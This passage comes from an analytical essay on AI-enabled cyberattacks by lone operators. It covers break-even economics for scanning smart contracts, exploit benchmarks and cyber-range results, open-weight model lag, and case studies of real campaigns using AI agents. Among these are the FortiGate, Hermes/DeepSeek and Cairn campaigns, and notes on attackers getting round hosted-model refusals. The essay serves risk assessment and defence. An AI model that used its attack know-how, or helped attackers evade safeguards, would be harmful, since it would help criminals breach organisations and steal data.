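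Gervais and Zhou add that attackers can reinvest more than defenders. A $100,000 theft pays for 33,000 scans, while the matching $10,000 bounty pays for only 3,300. This advantage seems less important when targets are limited, since even 3,300 scans would cover every contract in the October sweep.

The most important assumption is that the defender is a stranger working for a reward. An owner can scan a contract before launch, when there is no race to win, and avoid the whole loss instead of earning a tenth of it. With the corrected figures, a scan pays for itself when about $6,600 is at stake, half the attacker's break-even value. This calculation ignores the time needed to fix the flaw and assumes that the owner cares about losing money that mostly belongs to users. Still, it reverses the paper's result for new contracts with responsible owners. Gervais and Zhou suggest offering A1 directly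 to projects.

The attacker's advantage is much firmer against contracts already in use. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that owners may be anonymous and have no channel for reports, which makes a contract even harder to repair after launch.

### The costs missing from the formula

The $109 profit per find accounts only for the fee for running the model. Someone also has to build the scaffold, maintain access to blockchain data and check the results. An attacker who spent $10,000 on that work would need about 92 finds, or roughly 131,000 scans, to recover it. But only 2,849 contracts from six months of launches met the team's criteria, and the total profit from scanning them was $218. Even with a published scaffold, an attacker would need cheaper scans, better detection or richer targets to make a living this way.

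Other costs arise with each theft, including transaction fees, laundering and the risk of arrest. If these come to K dollars per successful theft, the break-even value becomes:

V* = c / (p × q) + K

Cheaper AI reduces only the cost of scanning. Even if scanning were free, a thief would have no reason to exploit a flaw worth less than K. If the thief would pay $1 million to avoid a prison sentence, a one-in-1,000 chance of that sentence adds $1,000 to K. That alone would make the average find in the October sweep unprofitable.

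K varies widely between people. It may be close to zero for someone in a country that won't prosecute, or for a teenager who doesn't think about prison. Small thefts are probably also less likely to be investigated, and the proceeds easier to launder. The risk of arrest should therefore deter some lone attackers, but not enough to make small contracts safe.

### Small, old and forgotten contracts

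Human labour used to make most small contracts unprofitable to attack. At the $500,000 salary in the Google estimates described earlier, a specialist costs about $2,000 per working day. If that specialist spent a day on each contract and found flaws at GPT-5's rate in the sweep, they would need about $2.8 million from each flawed contract to break even. A specialist ten times better at finding flaws would still need about $280,000, compared with $1,738 for the agent.

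Old contracts have other advantages for an attacker. Many predate programming tools that automatically block common errors, which raises p. If the owners have left, there may be nobody to watch for an attack or warn users, which raises q against defenders, though not against other thieves. Money may also stay in a contract long after its developers stop promoting it. In 2026, an attacker took about $1.34 million from pools that the exchange Raydium had retired years earlier, according to CryptoSlate's *The next DeFi drain could come from legacy contracts everyone forgot*.

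Some security firms already see the change the formula predicts. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that attackers now search even contracts that would yield only a few hundred dollars. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken described identical exploit attempts against many contracts at once. That suggests automation, but ordinary scripts can do this without AI, and security firms have an interest in selling protection against AI.

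CertiK recorded 73 attacks on flaws in contracts that were at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026). That is more than three times the 2025 monthly rate. The number of old contracts grows each year, but hardly fast enough to explain this increase. Cheaper searching for flaws is a plausible cause, although CertiK's Natalie Newson acknowledged that it is difficult to prove whether an attacker used AI.

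The best-known theft from an old contract fits the break-even argument less well. In January 2026, an attacker took $26 million from Truebit, whose contract had been vulnerable since its launch almost five years earlier. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that the contract had once held about $140 million. Even a very expensive human search would have been worthwhile for that much money. The long delay suggests that skilled people either never looked or missed the flaw. If AI helped, it probably did so more by widening the search or improving detection than by making scans cheaper.

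The same attacker had carried out a smaller exploit days before. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis took this as evidence of systematic scanning, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. Truebit had not published the contract's source code on a blockchain explorer, so a scan using the October team's filters would have skipped it.

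## Tests on other software, and the lag of open-weight models

A smart contract is usually a short program, while a web browser or an operating system has millions of lines of code. Developers of browsers and operating systems have also spent years adding defences so that one mistake doesn't give an attacker the whole machine. Few attackers could find or afford a specialist who can get past those defences. How much AI changes this for a lone attacker depends on how well the best hosted models do this work, and on how long it takes models that anyone can download to reach similar ability.

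### Taking over a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn 41 known flaws in V8 into working exploits. V8 is an engine in Chrome that also runs inside Edge and many server programs. Google had already fixed all 41 flaws, but exploiting them is still hard. In a competition for such exploits, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working one.

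For each flaw, the agent gets a short description, the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed it and a set of debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. V8's normal defences stay on. The most important is the *sandbox*, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's data so that a flaw in V8 doesn't expose the rest of the browser.

Earlier tests often counted a crash as a success, although a crash alone is of little use to a thief. ExploitBench instead grades 16 separate capabilities in five tiers, from the easiest to the hardest:

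- Tier 5: the agent's code reaches the faulty part of V8.
- Tier 4: it sets off the flaw, for example by crashing the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.
- Tier 3: it reads and changes memory of its choosing inside the sandbox.
- Tier 2: it does the same outside the sandbox.
- Tier 1: it redirects the program and finally runs any code it likes, known as *arbitrary code execution*.

A program grades the agents. To check tier 2, for instance, it hides a random number outside the sandbox and has the exploit fetch it. The number changes every time, so an agent can't pass by remembering an answer.

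Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, which reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, and only on one flaw. With OpenAI's own scaffold, it also achieved full code execution on that flaw, which no other public model managed on any flaw. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws with no special scaffold. Cheng and colleagues put the total at 21 after adding runs in which the test software reminded the agent to use its remaining turns or finish up.

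The reminders seem to save time more than they add ability. This matters for novices, who can do little to help a model beyond telling it to keep trying.

Mythos Preview also wrote some exploits of unusual quality. The publicly known exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Reliability matters a lot to an attacker, who may get only one try before the target notices.

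### A larger set of flaws

ExploitGym contains 898 patched flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. For each one, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit. It must gain access that the software should deny it, then use it to retrieve a secret. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent used the intended flaw.

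Cheng and colleagues report 157 such successes for Mythos Preview (17%) and 15 for Opus 4.6 (under 2%). Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months before announcing Mythos Preview. Including successes through other flaws, which would be just as useful to an attacker, raises the totals to 226 and 36.

GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, had 120 successes on ExploitGym, fairly close to Mythos Preview, but it was far behind on ExploitBench. This is probably because ExploitGym's standard test switches off several defences, including V8's sandbox, while ExploitBench leaves them on. The restricted model's main advantage in the spring of 2026 may therefore have been in defeating defences. Earlier tests could easily have missed this advantage because, according to Epoch AI, both models had come close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them.

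### Scores since the spring

By September, one of the two benchmarks was already too easy. These are the scores OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. The last column covers a new set of V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Newer V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
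| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

Anthropic reports that its restricted Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

An ExploitBench percentage counts capabilities rather than finished exploits, so a model could score 30% without ever taking control of V8. A score of 100% does include taking control, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that this score combines the results of five attempts at each flaw, with the patches and debugging tools supplied. It also describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

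OpenAI had the same worry about memory, so it built the newer set, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as 20 serious flaws. Astra scored 100% on the older set and 39.0% on the newer one, but the two scores probably measure different things. The newer figure appears to be a rate of full code execution, the hardest of the 16 capabilities. Since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number, the figure must be an average over repeated attempts rather than a count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. Memory may explain some of the fall, but it's impossible to tell how much from these two scores.

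The comparison between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same new flaws. Astra scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit.

Astra can often work without source code too. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic from its compiled form, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. This weakens one reason to expect banks to be safer than smart contracts, which is that most of the banks' code is private. But an attacker needs a copy of the compiled program to study it, and much of a bank's software runs only on the bank's own machines, so an outsider sees only its responses.

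In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an exploit that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could do such work across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

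Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, gives models goals to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards that apply to paying customers, and the version of Astra it launched refuses to write exploits. The scores indicate what a lone attacker could do with such a model if the safeguards failed, or if somebody published a comparable model without them.

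### A simulated company network

An exploit is only one part of a break-in. The attacker also has to move through the network, which had been harder for AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with weaknesses that an attacker can chain together.

One range, "The Last Ones", is a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to one part of the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack by itself. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

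AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the company network, in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which by March had seen no public model finish a simulated attack on a company. The best models were getting more than halfway, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best models available had made almost no progress.

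The ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. They have no defenders watching, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The agent doesn't have to find its own way into the network, and the designers have built in a complete route to the goal. In a real network, the attacker doesn't know how the owner has set things up, and there may be no such route.

Alarms alone could make a big difference. Suppose each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then stopped the attack. The chance of getting through unnoticed would be

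0.95³² ≈ 0.19

so a model that succeeds six times in ten without defenders would succeed about once in nine with them. The 5% is invented, but the National Cyber Security Centre did find that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The weakness in relying on this is that a lone attacker can try many companies. Twenty attempts at those odds would still produce about two successes, as long as the police didn't trace the other eighteen.

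The token limit in AISI's tests also makes models look weaker than they are. AISI stops each attempt at 100 million tokens, but found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. An attacker with a valuable target could pay for more tokens.

The Cooling Tower result is also the first direct sign that controlling the machinery, the hardest step towards damaging infrastructure, may be within reach. Murray and colleagues had assumed that only a capable state could attack infrastructure. Three successes on one simulated plant make it less safe to rule out lone attackers, but they don't overturn that assumption, since a real attacker would have to deal with equipment that varies from site to site and with safety systems that act independently.

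### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of the release lag. AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it was released.

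The models faced 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI concluded that the open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those it had tested in 2025.

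Neither model came close to Mythos Preview, so the estimate did not show whether open-weight developers could match Mythos Preview's large jump in ability. Later that month, AISI and CAISI tested a stronger model, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable hosted models did so on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

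However, Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. By that measure the lag was about three months, but one success in ten is weak evidence. An exact 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate is under 1% to about 45%. The browser exploit results alone would have suggested that Kimi K3 was far behind Mythos Preview.

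Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own service during the testing. TechInformed reported that the company later published the weights. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the hosted versions that an attacker can rent would have been less useful than the versions tested.

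Open-weight models have improved since. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so in the meantime anyone can study the fix and work out what it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and an attack would need only one click from the victim.

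This also answers one objection to ExploitBench, that giving the agent a patch is unrealistic. Attackers have the patch whenever developers publish a fix before shipping it. The price is also striking, because $1,000 is the whole budget of an operation at OC1, the lowest level on RAND's scale.

The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came out in December and covers three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest of the new ranges. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a restricted group in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful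 attack cost about $42.

Mythos-level ability, at least in network attacks, became widely available about six months after Cheng and colleagues made their forecast, at the early end of the period they predicted. Kimi K3's clearest weakness was in browser exploits, and success on cyber ranges doesn't prove that its successor has overcome it.

Other estimates of the lag differ. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases the estimate in its title on an index that Epoch AI builds from many cyber benchmarks, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Signal and Syntax reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across a range of subjects, a longer lag than AISI estimated for the same model on short cyber tasks. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best hosted models and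 Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several subjects (CAISI, via Signal and Syntax) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (AISI) | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks (Barry) | 6–7 months |
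| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer ranges (AISI) | About 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability (Raschka) | 93 days |

The measured lag depends as much on the test as on the model. GLM-5.2's lag is almost twice as long on a long attack as on short tasks. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few ranges for testing long attacks, but the long attack is closer to what an attacker would want. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so a determined user might find the lag slightly shorter.

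### Shorter lags and wider gaps

A shorter lag doesn't have to mean that open-weight models are closer in ability. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. If that length doubles every d months and open-weight models are L months behind, then the best hosted models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L / d)

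In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, hosted models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open-weight models can handle. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend predicted. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long.

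The doubling time is a rough estimate because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of those. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the success rates would be too high to calculate a trend.

Which of the two gaps matters depends on the target. A company that keeps improving its defences with the newest hosted models benefits from a wide gap in ability. A hospital that hasn't updated its systems in two years doesn't, because an attacker can break in with any model that is good enough. For the hospital, only the date when such a model becomes available matters. AISI found in December that the lag had broadly held while downloadable models had become more capable, which puts targets that don't update their defences at greater risk.

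### How the ability spreads

Open-weight models can get better at hacking without their developers intending it. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks, yet it did better on them than Opus 4.8. A model that improves at reading code and fixing its own errors will usually improve at finding flaws too. Opus 5 was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it found, so general progress may spread the ability to find flaws sooner than the ability to exploit them.

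Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can speed this up. It is much cheaper than working out how to build that model, but it works best for abilities that the stronger model shows in its answers. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much on exploits. Hosted models often refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers may have few good examples to copy. But too little training on the right kind of problem would produce the same pattern, so the ExploitBench scores aren't enough to determine how Moonshot trained its model.

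If the explanation is right, refusals stop some attackers from using a hosted model directly and also keep its most dangerous skills out of models trained to copy it. The second effect would weaken as open-weight developers learned to train those skills themselves.

Falling prices widen access even when ability stays the same. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four on that range, so a fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models being compared always solved. On those tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6. An attacker looking for easy targets would therefore gain much more from the older level of ability at $0.28 per task than from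 a small improvement in the best model, just as low costs make small contracts worth scanning.

Published scaffolds can spread expertise separately from any model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built one around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. The scaffold searched a test program for suspicious patterns, supplied handmade attacks and checked which ones crashed it. The scaffold and model together found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted. Without the handmade parts, the model caused no crashes and correctly pointed to only two of the nine.

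Most of the skill was therefore in the scaffold. The result is somewhat less alarming because the researchers knew what kinds of flaws to prepare for. But it also adds a concern, since anybody can copy a scaffold, and restrictions on strong models would not affect this one.

Riegler and colleagues also discuss AgentFlow, a system that improves its own scaffold by trial and error. With an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a major browser, two of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. It used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $65,000, or $6,500 per flaw. Few lone attackers could pay that much up front, and the total is well above the $10,000 limit for OC2. Someone who reused the finished scaffold would pay much less.

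Scaffolds don't fully replace a strong model, though. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one flaw with OpenAI's own scaffold, while Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 flaws without a scaffold.

### When a lone attacker can use it

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes between a model's release and the moment when a particular attacker has an *adequate substitute*, meaning something good enough for the job in question. A release lag of five months therefore doesn't mean that attacks begin after five months. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for breaking into a network.

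An attacker may also have several ways to get a substitute. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access through a middleman and releases by competitors. If each route succeeds at a constant average rate and the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is

1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

where each λ is the rate for one route. For example, three routes that would each take two years on average have a combined average wait of eight months. A state can pursue all of these routes at once. Commey treats low-skilled opportunists as having almost none of them until somebody releases a model openly, so a release changes their position the most.

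A lone attacker who can trick a hosted model into helping may not have to wait for an open-weight release. Counted from the hosted model's release, the attacker's wait is either the release lag plus the time needed to set up the open-weight model, or the time needed to get similar help some other way, whichever is shorter. If the release lag is five months and setup takes one month, most attackers would wait six months, but one who found a way around the hosted model's safeguards after two months would wait only two.

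The set-up time depends on money as well as skill. Woodward and Rogoyski give Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A lone attacker would have to rent powerful servers or use a company that runs the model for customers, and that company could monitor the attacker. Renting servers takes only hours, so the model's size adds more to the attacker's costs than to the set-up time. Smaller models avoid this problem but can usually do less.

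It is harder to estimate when attacks will occur, because they depend on more than ability. The attacker still has to choose a target, get in and find a way to profit, and may decide that the risk isn't worth it. Victims can then take months to notice, and many never say publicly what happened. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes what people called "Black October", a wave of serious flaw disclosures in October 2026, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. It came about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but disclosures are a poor measure of attacks, since many come from defenders who find a flaw first. The theft from Binance a few days later is also weak evidence because, as Lambert points out, the crypto industry has a very long history of hacks.

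Attacks can also come well before open-weight models catch up. CyberCartel, the group behind the automated attacks in Latin America, used Claude and Grok.

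## Documented attacks by lone operators

CyberCartel was a group, so its attacks reveal little about what one person can do. Three other campaigns from 2026 are more useful. In each, researchers found the attacker's server or control panel, with plans, logs or target lists on it, so they could see how the attacker and the AI divided the work.

### Six hundred firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. These devices control what traffic enters and leaves a network. Amazon's researchers found a public server holding the attacker's tools, attack plans and stolen files. They judged the attacker to be one person or a small group motivated by money, and knew of no link to a state.

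The firewalls' owners had left login pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. The attacker's software tried common passwords until some worked, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker then found more passwords and a map of the network behind each firewall in files stored on it.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to write tools, plan attacks and suggest next steps. They once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach machines that their own tools couldn't. The attacker ran the tools and decided when to give up. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, since they couldn't repair a failed exploit or improvise when a network didn't match the plan. Their notes record repeated failures against patched software, and they abandoned well-defended targets for easier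 ones.

The attacker still copied the full password databases of several organisations and went after backup systems, which often comes before a ransomware attack. AWS doesn't report any ransom or stolen money, or say what the campaign cost or how many firewalls the attacker tried.

AI probably helped least with breaking into the 600 firewalls, because an ordinary script can try common passwords on a long list of machines. The tools are better evidence that AI made the attacker more capable. The attacker had scripts in several programming languages for mapping networks, extracting passwords and sorting stolen data, a collection that AWS would normally expect from a well-resourced team. The code was crude and failed in unusual conditions, but it worked on poorly defended networks.

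Other attackers may not need a model to write such tools, because some are free to download. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru follows one open-source AI attack tool and expects it to make complex break-ins much easier for beginners.

### An agent's failures and its operator's successes

The next campaign was exposed when an AI agent that was supposed to start a file server for its operator mistakenly opened the operator's entire home directory to the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found target lists, attack scripts and the agent's logs there, and published its findings in July.

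The operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, claimed to be a security researcher and ran an automated service that collected news of serious flaws. They seem to have been much more skilled than the FortiGate attacker. They used the messaging app Telegram to give orders to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, with a DeepSeek model making the decisions.

The log of a session on May 7 shows that the operator gave DeepSeek one task and DeepSeek made a long series of choices after that. DeepSeek began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and found 84 copies online. One was running a vulnerable version, but its settings made the attack impossible. DeepSeek then dropped Langflow as too small a target, compared ten families of software by how many copies were exposed, and chose n8n, a program for automating routine tasks. China alone had 25,209 exposed copies.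 DeepSeek sampled about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. But the attack required a form that anyone could use without logging in, and DeepSeek couldn't find one on any of its targets.

The operator also attacked systems by hand, and all the confirmed compromises came from these manual attacks. They stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. One target was a Malaysian government body, which they attacked over several days. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack, so about 3% of the attempts succeeded. The true totals may be higher, because the operator had deleted another list of targets.

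Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding because it would have got into targets with weaker settings, but that is true of most failed attacks. DeepSeek never reached a target that was vulnerable to the flaws it had chosen, so the session isn't good evidence that it couldn't have exploited one. The session does suggest poor planning. DeepSeek chose the program and started examining targets before it noticed that the n8n attack needed an open form, which a careful person would have checked first.

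The operator had also tried hosted Western models. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The recorded use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was mostly connection tests, so we have no similar evidence about Anthropic. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but this operator used them through DeepSeek's online service, so the company could have closed the account.

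### A hundred companies for $5,000

Cairn is an open-source program that directs AI agents from a starting point to a goal. The agents post each fact they discover on a shared board and use those facts to choose their next step. A person can add hints, but they are optional. Its developer says Cairn was not meant for hacking.

In October, the security company NorForge searched the internet for Cairn control panels that people had left open. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 that were probably malicious. Fourteen seemed to belong together and contained over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia.

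Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributed the campaign to one Chinese-speaking hacker and identified victims by examining the Cairn activity. A longer version of the story, Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), says the campaign began on September 25. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. NorForge's Snorre Fagerland estimated that the models, apparently a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, had cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

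The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning beyond a novice who runs other people's tools.

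But the operator did more than write those few lines. Snorre describes an automated supply of tasks, including a list of shopping sites in four countries that software had already confirmed would accept orders. Somebody had to set that up, perhaps with AI doing some of the programming. The operator may also have been more than one person. NorForge calls the activity a "cluster", which means attacks grouped by shared features, however many people are behind them. Elsewhere it refers to a "group".

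One person could plausibly have run all of it. A hundred successes at 23 hours each is 2,300 hours, or about 288 eight-hour working days, and the agents did this in about three weeks. An expert might have needed less time per site, but could not have worked on so many at once. The estimated spending is also within the $10,000 limit for OC2 on RAND's scale.

Less is known about the harm. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. Deere, the farm equipment maker, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site was a separate one for product support. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed that someone had broken in, and the other listed victims didn't reply. Snorre thinks the aim was to keep access to shops and payment systems and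 make money from it later, which would mean that the agents had made the break-in cheap to carry out but the operator had yet to find a way to profit from it.

On other open Cairn panels, Fagerland saw one operator steal a large amount of credit card data and another try to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The Israeli firm Gambit Security reported in September that AI agents had breached 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 credit card records. In August, it had found Russian-speaking extortionists using Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, attributes the thefts Gambit reported in September to a hacking group, so they are better evidence of what the agents can do than of what lone attackers can do.

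### Three cases and no trend line

The main differences are in the table.

| | FortiGate | DeepSeek and Hermes | Cairn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | January–February | May | From late September |
| Targets tried | Unknown | More than 460 | More than 1,200 |
| Successes | More than 600 firewalls | 14, all by hand | More than 100 companies |
| Success rate | Unknown | About 3% | About 8% |
| Who chose the next step | The person, using AI-written plans | The agent when it failed, the person when they succeeded | Mostly the agents |
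| Model costs | Unknown | Unknown | About $5,000 |
| Confirmed harm | Stolen password databases | Data stolen from three organisations, commands run on 11 servers | Unauthorised access, with the extent of data theft unclear |

The rise from 3% to 8% is unlikely to be due to chance with this many targets, but it doesn't necessarily show progress because the two rates measure different things. The Hermes operator and agent mostly tried particular known flaws on many machines, while the Cairn agents could spend a day looking for any flaw in one shop's website.

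The FortiGate campaign can't extend the comparison back in time because its success rate is unknown. Its 600 successes could be 10% of 6,000 attempts or 0.1% of 600,000. The success counts of 600, 14 and 100 show no trend, and they aren't directly comparable because a firewall login is a different kind of success from a breached company.

Autonomy increased from case to case, but the operators, targets, scaffolds and models all changed as well. The Cairn agents may have done better because of a better model, a better scaffold or easier targets. Separating these explanations would require running the same model and scaffold on the same kind of target at different dates, as AISI does on its simulated networks.

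### How much the agents did alone

In the spring of 2026, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" and argued that AI mostly made familiar methods faster and cheaper. Its main example was the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to study hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly. CSIS concluded that the operator achieved far more than they could have without AI, but still directed every stage.

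CSIS knew of one major exception, a spying campaign disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025 in which an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the operation. However, the attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, and CSIS saw no sign that such attacks had become common or had spread to people with fewer resources.

The Hermes session fits that view well, since the agent made its own decisions and accomplished nothing, but the Cairn campaign doesn't. If NorForge's account is right, agents using commercially available models completed more than 100 break-ins after very short instructions. The sceptics were probably right about the spring, but by October their claim no longer held for the break-in itself.

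*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an attack on universities in East Asia in which the operator gave Cairn's agents a list of addresses and told them to gain control of a machine. The agents spent about 16 hours trying to get into one server. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff pages and research papers, and spent over six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. None of this worked, but they eventually found a zero-day in a medical-imaging program and used it to get in.

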